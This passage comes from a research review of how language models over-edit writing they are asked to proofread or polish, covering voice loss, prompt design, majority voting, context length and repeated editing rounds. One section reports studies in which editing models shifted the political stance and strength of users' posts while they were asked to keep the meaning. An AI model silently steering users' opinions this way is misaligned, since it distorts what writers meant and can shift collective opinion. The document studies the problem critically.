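That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Models usually remove contractions, but with the voice instruction the average change was close to zero. Clauses describing actions and perceptions also stopped disappearing (d went from −0.31 to −0.01). Models still added phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back". Perhaps they protected the features that people most readily associate with voice. The prompt mentioned emotional tone, and contractions are an obvious sign of informality, but hardly anyone could say how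 often they write "the" or "of". The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, also overshot, leaving the stories with slightly more contractions and shorter sentences than the originals. Making a story chattier than the original still changes the author's voice, even if the result sounds more personal.

In one example, the writer saw that a stranger on a chat server had changed their name to "disgusting trash" and messaged them to ask if they were okay. When given the voice instruction, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and described a happiness that "settles over you softly". This example is extreme, like van Nuenen's others, but it shows how a model can misread the request. "Voice" can mean this writer's habits, or the intimate, expressive manner that people praise when they say a piece of writing has a strong voice.

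Van Nuenen didn't test the voice instruction alongside a request to proofread, or a more specific version such as "keep my contractions and short sentences".

### Asking the model to keep the meaning

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models preserve an opinion when they polish a post about it. They used nine models from five families: eight open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The standing instructions told each model to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The request was to improve a post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version.

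The posts were tweets for or against abortion, atheism, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Classifiers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by how closely it resembled human posts with each label. If a model preserved people's opinions, the average score should have stayed about the same.

The edits shifted posts in a consistent direction. Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear shift. The researchers' own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), adds that the models' edits favoured gun control and marijuana legalisation and opposed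 the death penalty.

These shifts happened in posts that stayed on the same side of the issue. The main analysis left out any edited post that had switched sides, since its author would be unlikely to publish it. In an invented example from the paper, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education, and the model returns a post that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The user was already in favour, but the edit removed their caution. This changes the meaning only slightly but the voice a lot, because the strength of an author's stance is part of their voice.

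The views in the models' own statements explain some of this. When Tsirtsis and colleagues prompted each model for a statement on each topic, the statement's stance correlated moderately with the direction in which the model shifted people's posts (r = 0.41). But the models' statements were favourable to atheism, while their edits moved posts against it. Gemma also moved posts in favour of both Clinton and Trump, so part of the shift may be towards enthusiasm in general rather than a political position.

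The scores come from sentence embeddings, not human readers, so a change in style alone could shift them if the favourable tweets in the collection were also better written. The experiment shows that telling models to keep the meaning wasn't enough, but not how much it helped, because every model got that instruction.

A small shift matters more if many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users who repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those in the posts they see. When 60% of users let Gemma edit their posts about abortion, average opinion eventually moved up to 8.9 times as far as it would have after a single round of editing. That multiple depends on assumptions about how easily people change their minds.

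### When the product has its own instructions

The company that runs an app usually adds its own instructions to the writer's request, often hidden from the writer, and these can change the result. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to instructions of this kind, the models' bias in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

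X has a button that gets an explanation of a post from its model, Grok, and the company has published the prompt it uses. The researchers also ran that prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and collected 1,170 statements from Grok's explanations. They used GPT-5.4 to classify which side each statement supported. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points.

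The researchers removed the prompt's four content guidelines one at a time and found that one accounted for most of the gap: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The guideline ends with the goal "remain objective", but that didn't cancel the effect of the more specific instruction before it.

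This test covered only one topic and one model, and it involved explaining a post rather than editing one. Still, an editing tool works in much the same way. If an app has hidden instructions to make posts engaging, they compete with a user's request to "just fix the typos," and the user can't see them.

### A rule, some examples and a list

Karpo and Chernodub tested more precise limits on sentences from English essays, mostly by learners. Their plain request was to fix "all grammatical and spelling errors". A second prompt added a minimal-edit rule to fix each error with the smallest possible edit, without paraphrasing, improving fluency or making stylistic changes. This is much tighter than the "minimal" request in the student-essay experiment, which restricted only the word count. Other prompts added eight examples of corrected sentences, a list of 25 error types, or both.

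These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with all scores out of 100:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Minimal-edit rule | 56.4 | 27.6 | 46.7 |
| Rule and list | 52.6 | 27.5 | 44.5 |
| Rule and examples | 58.1 | 30.1 | 49.0 |
| Rule, examples and list | 57.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 |

These scores mean that for every 100 errors in the answer key, the plain request led Qwen to fix 47 and make about 57 changes that weren't in the key. With the minimal-edit rule, it fixed 28 and made about 21 other changes. The rule therefore prevented about 36 needless edits but also 19 corrections. F0.5 hardly changed because these two effects nearly cancelled out. A poet might accept fewer corrections to avoid the needless edits, but a job applicant might not.

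The rule had similar effects on the six commercial models. Across all seven models, recall fell by 6 to 22 points, while F0.5 rose by 1.1 to 10.9 points for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, where it barely changed. Adding examples recovered some of the lost corrections for six of the seven. With the examples, Qwen corrected two or three more of every 100 errors and made almost no extra needless edits.

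The list of error types was less useful. Adding it to the rule and examples improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered those of Qwen and the other four commercial models, including GPT-5.4. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that only the strongest models treat the list as a strict limit, and that for the others it is just noise.

The contents of the list may be another reason. It permits a model to replace a "wrong" noun, verb, adjective or adverb. One of its examples changes "ambulate" to "walk", which a model could do even if the writer chose "ambulate" as a joke. The list also permits changing "n't" to "not" and "color" to "colour", and it has a category for complex errors that need "minimal paraphrasing". The 25 types come from ERRANT, the scoring program, which uses them to label the edits it finds. Most possible rewordings fit one of the labels, so the list rules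 out very little.

### What a more carefully tuned prompt can do

Karpo and Chernodub then used Claude Opus 4.6, with guidance from a researcher, to revise the prompt one rule at a time and keep only the revisions that raised F0.5. They assessed about a hundred candidates for each of four models.

The version for Gemini replaces the 25 types with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, including bans on swapping synonyms, restructuring sentences and changing style or register. It also tells the model to leave the original unchanged when in doubt, because "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake." One of its five examples is a sentence that needs no correction.

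With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.32 on a standard test, against 78.70 for the best single model fine-tuned for the task. These figures can't be compared with the table above because scores run much higher on this test. Qwen, given the same prompt, scored 50.7 on the earlier sentences and 67.7 here. Gemini's precision rose from 74.1 with the full list and examples to 82.3 with the tuned prompt, while its recall, calculated from the other two scores, fell from about 68 to 66.

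That is a much better trade-off than Qwen's, although even the best prompt left about a third of the listed errors in place. The wording was only partly responsible for the high score, because Gemini also corrected the sentences in batches of 15, which by itself reduces needless edits. Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration only once and used no human judges.

A prompt that suits one model can make another edit too little. On the earlier set of sentences, Qwen's recall was 6.8 with the Gemini prompt, compared with 30.2 with the version that had the rule, examples and list. Larger batches probably explain some of that drop, but a small model may also stop editing when told that every unnecessary edit is a mistake.

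The tuned prompts would also lead to different edits of the boat paragraph. The versions for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tell the model to replace a comma between two complete sentences with a full stop, so "March, he never told anyone why" should become two sentences. The Gemini version allows only a few punctuation fixes, which don't include this one. But it does list "me went" and "quick" for "quickly" as errors to fix, so a model following it could well correct "Me and my brother" and "so regular".

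### Keeping only the edits that recur

Another approach is to let the model over-edit and then discard the edits that look accidental. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) do this in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* by having one model correct the same sentence eight times. A program lists the edits in each version, counts how many versions contain each edit, and keeps those that reach a threshold, such as seven out of eight. It then applies those edits to the original sentence, so everything else stays as the author wrote it.

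The idea is that a real error usually has one obvious correction, while there are many ways to make a sentence smoother. If a model makes a particular edit with probability *q* each time, independently, the chance that the edit appears in at least seven of eight versions is

8*q*⁷(1 − *q*) + *q*⁸

Voting removes almost all the edits that the model makes only occasionally, but it keeps almost all those that the model makes nearly every time. An edit that the model makes 20% of the time survives the vote less than 0.01% of the time. One that it makes half the time survives 3.5% of the time, and one that it makes 95% of the time survives 94% of the time.

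Goto and colleagues compared voting with an ordinary single correction. They chose the threshold for each model and type of text in advance, using separate sentences.

| Text | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly learners' essays | Qwen3-8B | 54.8 → 73.8 | 62.9 → 53.7 |
| Mostly learners' essays | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 → 66.9 | 61.6 → 51.5 |
| Mostly learners' essays | Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 → 65.0 | 64.4 → 60.3 |
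| Web pages with few errors | Qwen3-8B | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 |
| Web pages with few errors | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 |
| Web pages with few errors | Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 |

Voting raised precision and lowered recall every time, much as the minimal-edit rule did. Some of the improvement is unrelated to style, since voting also removes irrelevant text that a model adds to its answer. Voting also makes the result depend less on how the user words the request. Over ten prompts on the essays, the standard deviation of Gemma's F0.5 fell from 2.6 to 1.2. However, voting requires generating eight times as many versions. Careful wording can achieve about as much, at least for Qwen, which had an F0.5 of 68.7 on the essays with voting and 68.8 with a single version from Karpo and Chernodub's tuned prompt.

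Voting can't filter out a needless change that the model makes every time, and this evidently happened with the web pages. The threshold there was eight out of eight, so an edit survived only if the model made it in all eight versions. Even so, 58% to 62% of the surviving edits weren't in the answer key. Some probably fixed real errors that the human annotators had missed, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

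In one of the paper's examples, a learner had written "when the semester start", "can not" and the British spelling "travelling". Llama corrected "start", but it also needlessly contracted "can not" and Americanised "travelling". Raising the threshold from four votes out of eight to seven removed both needless changes and kept the correction. In another case, raising the threshold removed a correct edit.

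Voting on edits has a serious weakness if the aim is to protect a voice. The edits that impose a model's default style are the most likely to win, because the model makes them so consistently. In van Nuenen's repeat runs, the three versions of a story agreed closely on most markers of style (the median intraclass correlation was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Similar totals don't prove that the individual edits were the same, but they suggest that rewriting a story again seldom produces a different style.

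Voting would probably preserve an author's unusual phrases but lose contractions and punctuation habits, because a model's edits to unusual phrases vary more between versions. Suppose a model edits "she stank of diesel" in all eight versions, using "reeked" in four and "smelled strongly" in the other four. Neither edit gets the seven votes it needs, so "stank" stays. If the model expands "can't" to "cannot" every time, that edit passes. Goto and colleagues scored only corrections, so this prediction is untested.

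### Tightening one request

The boat paragraph shows what each kind of limit can add. Suppose its author first writes "Make this better", then asks for corrections instead, and then keeps adding instructions.

| Wording | What it rules out | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct the mistakes in this." | A new tone, new details, a stronger ending | Advice on weak phrasing or structure |
| "Make the smallest edit that fixes each one, and don't paraphrase." | "He had owned her for forty years" | Help with clumsy sentences, and some ordinary corrections |
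| "Keep my dialect, such as 'Me and my brother' and 'so regular'." | Standardising the narrator's grammar | Slips that happen to look like dialect |
| "Leave my commas and sentence breaks alone." | Splitting the first sentence after "March" | A comma that really does mislead the reader |
| "If you aren't sure something is a mistake, leave it and list it below." | Silent decisions about borderline cases | Time spent reading the list |

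A model that followed all of these instructions would change only "deisel" and "isnt", as the proofreader did. The much shorter request "Correct only spelling and apostrophes" would give the same result here. But a model following it would leave a missing word or a wrong tense elsewhere in the story, which the longer request allows it to fix.

The instruction about dialect works only if the writer knows what to name. She can probably list her favourite expressions but not how often she uses function words, which were among the features that responded least to van Nuenen's request to preserve the voice. A ban on paraphrasing covers function words even if she doesn't notice them, because any sentence the model leaves alone keeps them. So "don't reword my sentences" is probably a safer instruction than "keep my voice", though none of these studies compared the two on the same texts.

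She could also ask for a list of corrections, each with the old and new wording, instead of a corrected copy. She would then apply the edits to the original draft herself, much as Goto and colleagues' program does, so nothing could change without her seeing it. This takes a minute for a paragraph, but for a long report with hundreds of typos, she may prefer to take the corrected copy and risk a few changes she didn't ask for.

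## Does more text in the context lead to more rewriting?

A model that returns a corrected copy of a 20-page report reproduces far more sentences than one that corrects a letter, so it has more chances to change something by accident. It is less obvious whether the model also treats each sentence differently when there is more text around it.

"More text" can mean a longer document, more passages to edit in one request, or more material that the model should leave alone, such as other files and earlier messages. These often increase together. A writer who wants her whole report proofread gives the model a long document and many passages to edit. But if she attaches the report for reference and wants help with only one paragraph, the context is just as long and there is only one passage to edit.

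### The rate per sentence and the total per document

Suppose a model makes an unwanted change in 2% of sentences, independently of one another. The chance that a text of *n* sentences has no unwanted changes is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 67% for 20 sentences but only 1.8% for 200. On average, the model makes unwanted changes to 0.4 sentences in the short text and 4 in the long one. If a study counted only how many documents contained an unwanted change, the model would appear less reliable on longer texts, even though the rate per sentence was the same.

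The rate at which a model changes sentences may vary. A model could become more careless or more cautious in a long text, and it is more likely to alter an odd sentence than a plain one. One change can also make another more likely. If a model changes "She leaked" to "It leaked" in the boat paragraph, it will probably also change "where she isnt" in the next sentence.

The share of documents left unchanged depends heavily on whether the edits are concentrated in a few documents. A model that rewrote every sentence in 2% of documents and copied the rest perfectly would have an average rate of 2% per sentence, but a 200-sentence document would come back unchanged 98% of the time. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and changing each sentence independently. When Karpo and Chernodub gave Qwen3-8B one sentence at a time, it made an average of 1.19 word changes per sentence, but it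 left 43.8% of sentences alone and made 44 changes in one sentence.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of length with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document's content survives a series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, music notation and fiction, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Checking thousands of edits by hand would be very expensive, so the benchmark uses *round trips*, in which a model makes an edit and then reverses it. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. The main experiment chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

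For each kind of document, a program picks out the important parts and compares them with the original. If a recipe's 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, the score falls, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score. A score of 100 means that all the content survived. A model could also score 100 by doing nothing, so Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 check 12,409 editing steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them.

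The length experiment used five documents of about 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), along with shorter versions made by removing entries. GPT 5.4 made the same six kinds of edit to every version, with no other files in its context.

| Length in tokens | Content preserved after 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% |
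| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% |

After one round trip, GPT 5.4 lost 2.7% of the shortest documents and 9.9% of the longest. These scores are shares of the document, so a constant error rate would have produced roughly the same score at every length. The error rate was therefore higher in the longest documents. If the score were a simple share of tokens, the loss would be about 27 tokens in the shortest documents and 990 in the longest, which is about 37 times as much damage in documents ten times as long.

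The scores after two interactions are noisy. There were only five documents at each length, and the 6,000-token versions scored highest. The pattern after 20 interactions is much clearer, partly because damage builds up over the rounds.

The five documents were a ledger, a calendar, a playlist, a list of satellites and a spreadsheet. They suit this experiment because they still make sense after you remove entries, but none of them is prose. In a separate analysis, GPT 5.2 preserved slightly less content in documents that read like ordinary prose than in those that looked like data or code (d = −0.26). There is no reason to expect essays to be safer than lists, but the five-document experiment can't show how much an essay's length matters.

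The main experiment also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of unneeded files on the same subject, such as the non-profit's policy on reimbursing expenses. Removing these files raised GPT 5.4's score after 20 interactions from 71.5 to 77.8. Three older GPT models gained between 3 and 8 points. After a single round trip, removing the files had a much smaller effect, from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 0.8. An unnecessary attachment therefore probably does little harm to the content of a single edit.

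### Larger batches, fewer edits

Karpo and Chernodub got a seemingly opposite result when they varied how many sentences a model corrected at once. They gave models 4,384 sentences, mostly from learners' essays, in numbered batches of 1, 2, 5, 15, 30, 60 or 120. The prompt asked for minimal edits, and the models returned a corrected version of each sentence.

The table compares single sentences with batches of 120. The last two columns show how many corrections and needless edits each model made for every 100 errors in the answer key. They are calculated from the precision and recall that Karpo and Chernodub report.

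| Model | Sentences left untouched | Errors corrected | Needless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% → 80.7% | 33 → 11 | 27 → 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31.7% → 49.2% | 44 → 37 | 36 → 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% → 50.5% | 52 → 38 | 37 → 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% → 47.0% | 48 → 38 | 36 → 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% → 51.3% | 41 → 39 | 21 → 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.6% → 48.0% | 36 → 41 | 22 → 22 |
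| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.2% → 34.8% | 53 → 53 | 44 → 46 |

Every model left more sentences untouched in the large batches, and five of the seven made fewer needless edits. Most of those five also missed more errors. Qwen corrected only 11 of every 100 errors in the large batches. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, making almost half as many needless edits while correcting about a fifth to a quarter fewer errors.

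Claude Sonnet 4.6 left slightly more sentences untouched but edited the others more heavily, so the share of untouched sentences can mislead. The share of sentences with six or more word changes rose from 2.7% to 4.2%, and the average number of changes per sentence rose from 1.19 to 1.30.

An automatic fluency score also fell for all seven models as the batches grew. Karpo and Chernodub count this as a drawback of large batches, but it could be an advantage for a writer who wants to keep her own slightly awkward phrasing.

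### Could the model be spreading its attention too thin?

Karpo and Chernodub suggest that large batches dilute the model's attention. At many points in its calculations, a model takes a weighted average of information from the tokens in its context. It gives each token a score *s*, and the token's weight is

exp(*s*) / (sum of exp(*s*) over all tokens)

Attention weights always add up to 1, so any extra token takes some weight from the others. If one relevant token has exp(*s*) = 99 and 99 irrelevant tokens have exp(*s*) = 1 each, the relevant token gets half the weight. With 9,900 irrelevant tokens, it gets about 1%. On this account, a model editing a single sentence can put enough weight on it to polish it, but a model editing 120 sentences responds only to obvious errors.

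The model could avoid this dilution by raising the important token's score. An increase of 4.6 would keep half the weight on that token, because exp(4.6) is about 100. Models can learn to do this, since otherwise they could hardly use long contexts. Dilution could also have the opposite effect on editing. If the model pays less attention to the draft's next word, it might copy that word less reliably and so make more changes.

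Karpo and Chernodub call their explanation a conjecture and didn't examine the models' attention. Other explanations seem just as plausible. For instance, a model that has copied ten sentences unchanged may be more likely to copy the eleventh, because its own output has set a pattern. To tell these apart, researchers could give a model one sentence to correct and add 119 others that it should only read. If dilution is responsible, the extra sentences should make the model edit that one sentence less, even though it doesn't copy the others out.

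### Why both results can be right

A model that overlooks an error while correcting a list of sentences leaves the author's wording unchanged, but a model that overlooks an entry while splitting a ledger loses that entry. If a long context makes models overlook more, it would therefore increase both the number of untouched sentences and the amount of lost content. This fits the results of both experiments, although neither tested it directly.

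The tasks in DELEGATE-52 require large changes, so a model can't avoid damaging the document by leaving it unchanged. Scores were somewhat lower on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying content than on local ones such as altering short pieces of text. But the correlations were tiny (−0.08 for splitting and merging, +0.07 for altering short pieces) and come from one model.

The measures also count different things, and neither measures voice. DELEGATE-52 ignores rewording that keeps the meaning, while Karpo and Chernodub count every changed word. They count changing "200 g" to "800 g" as one edit, the same as changing "anyone" to "anybody".

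Karpo and Chernodub also shuffled their sentences, so each batch was a list of unrelated sentences. No sentence had to agree with the one before it in tense, pronouns or tone. They acknowledge that models may behave differently when the sentences belong together, as in an essay.

The batches were also fairly short. The sentences averaged about 20 words, so even 120 of them came to only about 2,400 words, or 3,200 tokens. Most of the decline in GPT 5.4's scores came at greater lengths. A model could edit more cautiously as a text grows from one sentence to a few pages and still become less reliable with very long documents.

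### Editing one sentence with the whole document alongside

Researchers can isolate the effect of surrounding text by keeping a passage the same and changing only the text around it. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) did this with machine translations from English into Korean. Four models revised the translations one sentence at a time. In one condition, the input included only the sentence and its English source. The other condition added the whole document in both languages, which raised the average input for GPT-4o mini from 231 tokens to about 15,600.

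The table shows the number of edits as a percentage of the text's length.

| Model | Sentence alone | With the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.0% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.5% | 96.4% |

All four models edited more when they had the document. Some of this editing was useful. In one conversation, a model made a line more casual to match the surrounding dialogue. In another case, a model used material from elsewhere in the document to expand a short headline about women's equality into a paragraph about the World Bank. Three professional translators ranked GPT-4o mini's versions slightly higher when it had the document, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

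The effect of document length depended on the model. With GPT-4o mini, including the document caused about half as much extra editing for the longest documents as for the shortest. With Llama 3 8B, it caused about 50% more for the longest than for the shortest. But Llama was badly suited to the task because its context could hold only about 8,000 tokens and Meta didn't officially support Korean. All four models are also now old.

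The drafts were machine translations, so they had no author's voice to lose. The models were also allowed to improve the text, so more editing doesn't necessarily mean over-editing. The casual dialogue shows that surrounding text can help a model choose the right register for a sentence. A writer who pastes in only one paragraph of a letter may avoid stray changes to the rest, but she also gives the model less evidence of how she writes.

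### Does style change more in longer texts?

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, come closer to measuring the effect of length on style. They asked models to improve argumentative texts, from very short arguments to student essays. For four open models, they calculated how strongly the original's length correlated with the changes.

| Change | Correlation with original length |
|---|---|
| Number of merged sentences | 0.64 |
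| Different words divided by total words | 0.46 |
| Number of deleted sentences | 0.27 |
| Average word length | 0.19 |
| Average words per sentence | −0.29 |

The largest correlation is the least informative because longer texts have more sentences to merge. The number of merges would rise with length even if the model merged the same share of sentences every time. The second figure has a similar problem, because shortening a text usually raises its share of distinct words, and the models mostly shortened the longer texts.

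The last two measures are fairer because they are averages. Longer originals tended to gain longer words and shorter sentences, but length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in one measure and 8% in the other.

Even these weak effects may not be due to length. The shortest texts and the essays came from different collections, so they also differed in subject and structure. The models expanded the shortest texts by about 40%, but cut the other collections by between 5% and 37% on average. Perhaps a model has a default length as well as a default style, and moves both short and long arguments towards it.

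Other studies of style don't settle whether more text leads to more rewriting. Shan and colleagues grouped their documents by length to check that length wasn't producing their results, but they didn't report whether longer documents changed more. Van Nuenen's stories were mostly too short to answer the question. A better test would cut the same essays to several lengths, as Laban and colleagues did with lists, then give a model the same editing request for each version and compare the stylistic changes per 100 words.

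No one has run that test yet, and the number of edits is only a rough stand-in for a change in style. When people edited a model's drafts for Baumler and colleagues, those who edited more passages brought the draft's style closer to their own, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). The correlation with the average length of their edits was even weaker (r = 0.21).

### Changing a passage without copying the rest

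All four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested did worse when given basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, although tools that let a model write only the changes should in principle reduce the damage. GPT 5.4's score after 20 interactions was 71.5 without the tools and 68.3 with them, and the average drop across the four models was about 6 points.

This isn't a good test of targeted editing, because even GPT 5.4 wrote files directly for 49% of its edits. It ran only code for 45% and combined the two methods for the rest, while GPT 4.1 ran only code for 10%. The tools also added to the context. GPT 5.4 opened only 16% of the irrelevant files but processed about twice as much input as it did without tools, because each edit took several steps. Laban and colleagues note that more sophisticated tools might do better.

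Targeted editing has its own difficulties. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) argues that the usual formats for listing changes are efficient but less natural for models than complete code, which they learned from. It proposes a compromise in which the model rewrites the whole block of code around each change. The equivalent in prose would be to replace a full sentence or paragraph and leave the rest of the document alone.

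Search-and-replace editing also becomes riskier as a text gets longer, because the quoted words are more likely to appear in several places. "The boat" occurs once in the boat paragraph but might occur hundreds of times in a novel. In a set of 97 edits that Liu examined, search and replace used an average of 48 tokens, compared with 274 for a full copy. However, 11 of the edits failed, all because of ambiguous matches. Line numbers avoided this problem but used more tokens.

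Liu wrote these instructions from the known correct answers instead of having a model produce them. The full copies therefore could not contain errors, so the comparison leaves out the main risk of copying.

A model that can reliably replace text still has to find the right place to do it. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* studies models that can fill gaps in an existing text. They did better when the researchers marked the correct place than when the models had to find it, both in code and in a small test on 64 sentences from Wikipedia. In the code tests, marking too much of the surrounding text also caused errors, because the models had to recreate parts that were already right. A writer can avoid both problems by highlighting only the sentence she wants changed, but in a long report she first has to find the sentences that need work.

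## What happens when a text goes through many rounds of editing?

Few people stop after one request. A writer might ask a model to correct a letter, then shorten it, then make it warmer. By the third request, the model is usually editing text it has already edited twice.

If she does all this in one chat, the conversation also gets longer, so her draft and early instructions make up a shrinking share of the context. This is a separate problem from repeated regeneration. A program that opens a new session for every edit avoids a long conversation, but it still sends the text through the model each time.

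### Losing content round by round

The best evidence on repeated regeneration is from DELEGATE-52, the benchmark in which models make an edit and then reverse it. Laban and colleagues scored how much of each document's content survived. These are the three best of the 19 models:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
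| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

After 20 interactions, these three had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. In a longer experiment, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% after 100 interactions. It lost about 27 points in the first 20 interactions and only 14 in the next 80. The damage may have slowed because the parts that are easiest to damage go first. The longer runs also repeated the same few tasks, and Laban and colleagues found that repeating a single edit does less damage than rotating between different ones.

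The averages make the decline look smoother than it is. Laban and colleagues count a round trip as a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures are rare but account for about 80% of the total loss, and in many other rounds the document comes back almost intact. A writer could therefore find nothing wrong in the first four versions of a report and still lose a section in the fifth.

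Choosing a model by its early results can also be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after two interactions (91.5% and 91.1%), but after 20, GPT 5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are probably harder to notice.

Every step ran in a new session, so these results aren't evidence about long chats. The scoring ignores rewording that keeps the meaning, so the results aren't evidence about voice either.

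### Random changes and a steady pull

Later rounds seldom restore lost content, so these losses add up even if they are random. But a later round can undo a change in style. For example, a model might remove a comma in one round and add it back in the next.

Suppose a writer uses 5 contractions per 100 words, the model's default is 1, and each round closes 20% of the remaining distance. After *n* rounds, the share of the distance left is 0.8ⁿ:

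| Rounds | Distance to the default already closed | Contractions per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.4 |

Suppose instead that each round adds or removes 0.8 contractions at random. After ten rounds, the number of contractions in a typical text will have changed by about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5, because many of the changes cancel out. Some texts will have gained contractions and others lost them, so the average over many writers will still be about 5.

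All these numbers are invented, and real editing could involve both processes. To tell them apart, researchers would need to save every version of many texts by different writers. A steady pull should move the average towards the model's default and make the writers' texts more alike, while random changes should leave the average unchanged and spread the texts out. Including writers on both sides of the default would help, since a pull should move them in opposite directions.

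Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, turn this idea into a measurement. They fit a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its starting value:

final value = *a* + *s* × starting value

Texts keep their differences if *s* is 1 and all end at the same value if *s* is 0. When *s* is between 0 and 1, the line implies a resting point at *a* / (1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor, with a strength of 1 − *s*. In the contraction example, ten rounds of steady pull would give *s* = 0.107 and *a* = 0.893, so the attractor is at 1 contraction per 100 words and its strength is 0.89. Noise in measuring the starting value also lowers *s*, so a weak attractor may not be real.

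### What the telephone game shows

Perez and colleagues had each of six models process 20 human texts 50 times, with each output becoming the next input. They tracked toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty. Reading difficulty is the closest of these to style, since its formula uses sentence length and the share of difficult words.

The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Attraction was strongest when the instruction was to continue the text, weaker when it was to take inspiration from it, and weakest when it was to rephrase it without changing the meaning. A separate experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed confirmed that more freedom led to stronger attraction. If editing works the same way, repeated vague requests should move a text further toward the attractor than repeated narrow ones.

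Models also differed in their effect on length, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortening the texts on average and GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthening them. In the two models that Perez and colleagues compared with their base versions, post-training moved the attractor towards texts that were shorter and harder to read.

In some cases, difficulty was about the same after one round but very different after many. This happened less often with rephrasing than with the freer tasks, so the result of one round may better predict later results when the instruction is narrow.

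### Texts that stop changing

Later experiments suggest a text often settles quickly if the model gets the same request every time. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times. Each time, they asked it to improve clarity, conciseness and scientific style without changing the technical content.

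At a temperature of 0, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a point where the model returned it unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, the model kept making small changes, but these also shrank quickly:

size of edit ≈ 0.0585 × exp(−0.923*t*) + 0.007

Here *t* is 0 for the first revision, 1 for the second and so on. Leaving out a floor of 0.7%, each revision was about 40% as large as the one before, and the first accounted for about 60% of all the editing.

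A steady pull would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show where the pull leads. Wu and colleagues describe the end point as an equilibrium that the model prefers. They compared each abstract with its own earlier versions, so the abstracts could have settled without becoming more alike. The result could also mean that GPT-5.5 ran out of improvements to make.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared versions of ten abstracts and chose the final one every time. The average score it gave for scientific style rose from 3.5 out of 5 for the originals to 4.1 after one revision and 5.0 after ten. The rise from 4.1 to 5.0 is surprisingly large given how little the text changed after the first few rounds. These scores don't measure whether the abstracts kept their authors' style.

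The test also included 15 abstracts from 2020, before ChatGPT. Their first revision was larger, at 7.6%. Perhaps the 2025 abstracts were already closer to a model's style because some of their authors had used one. But the sample is small, and writing conventions may have changed for other reasons.

### Texts that alternate

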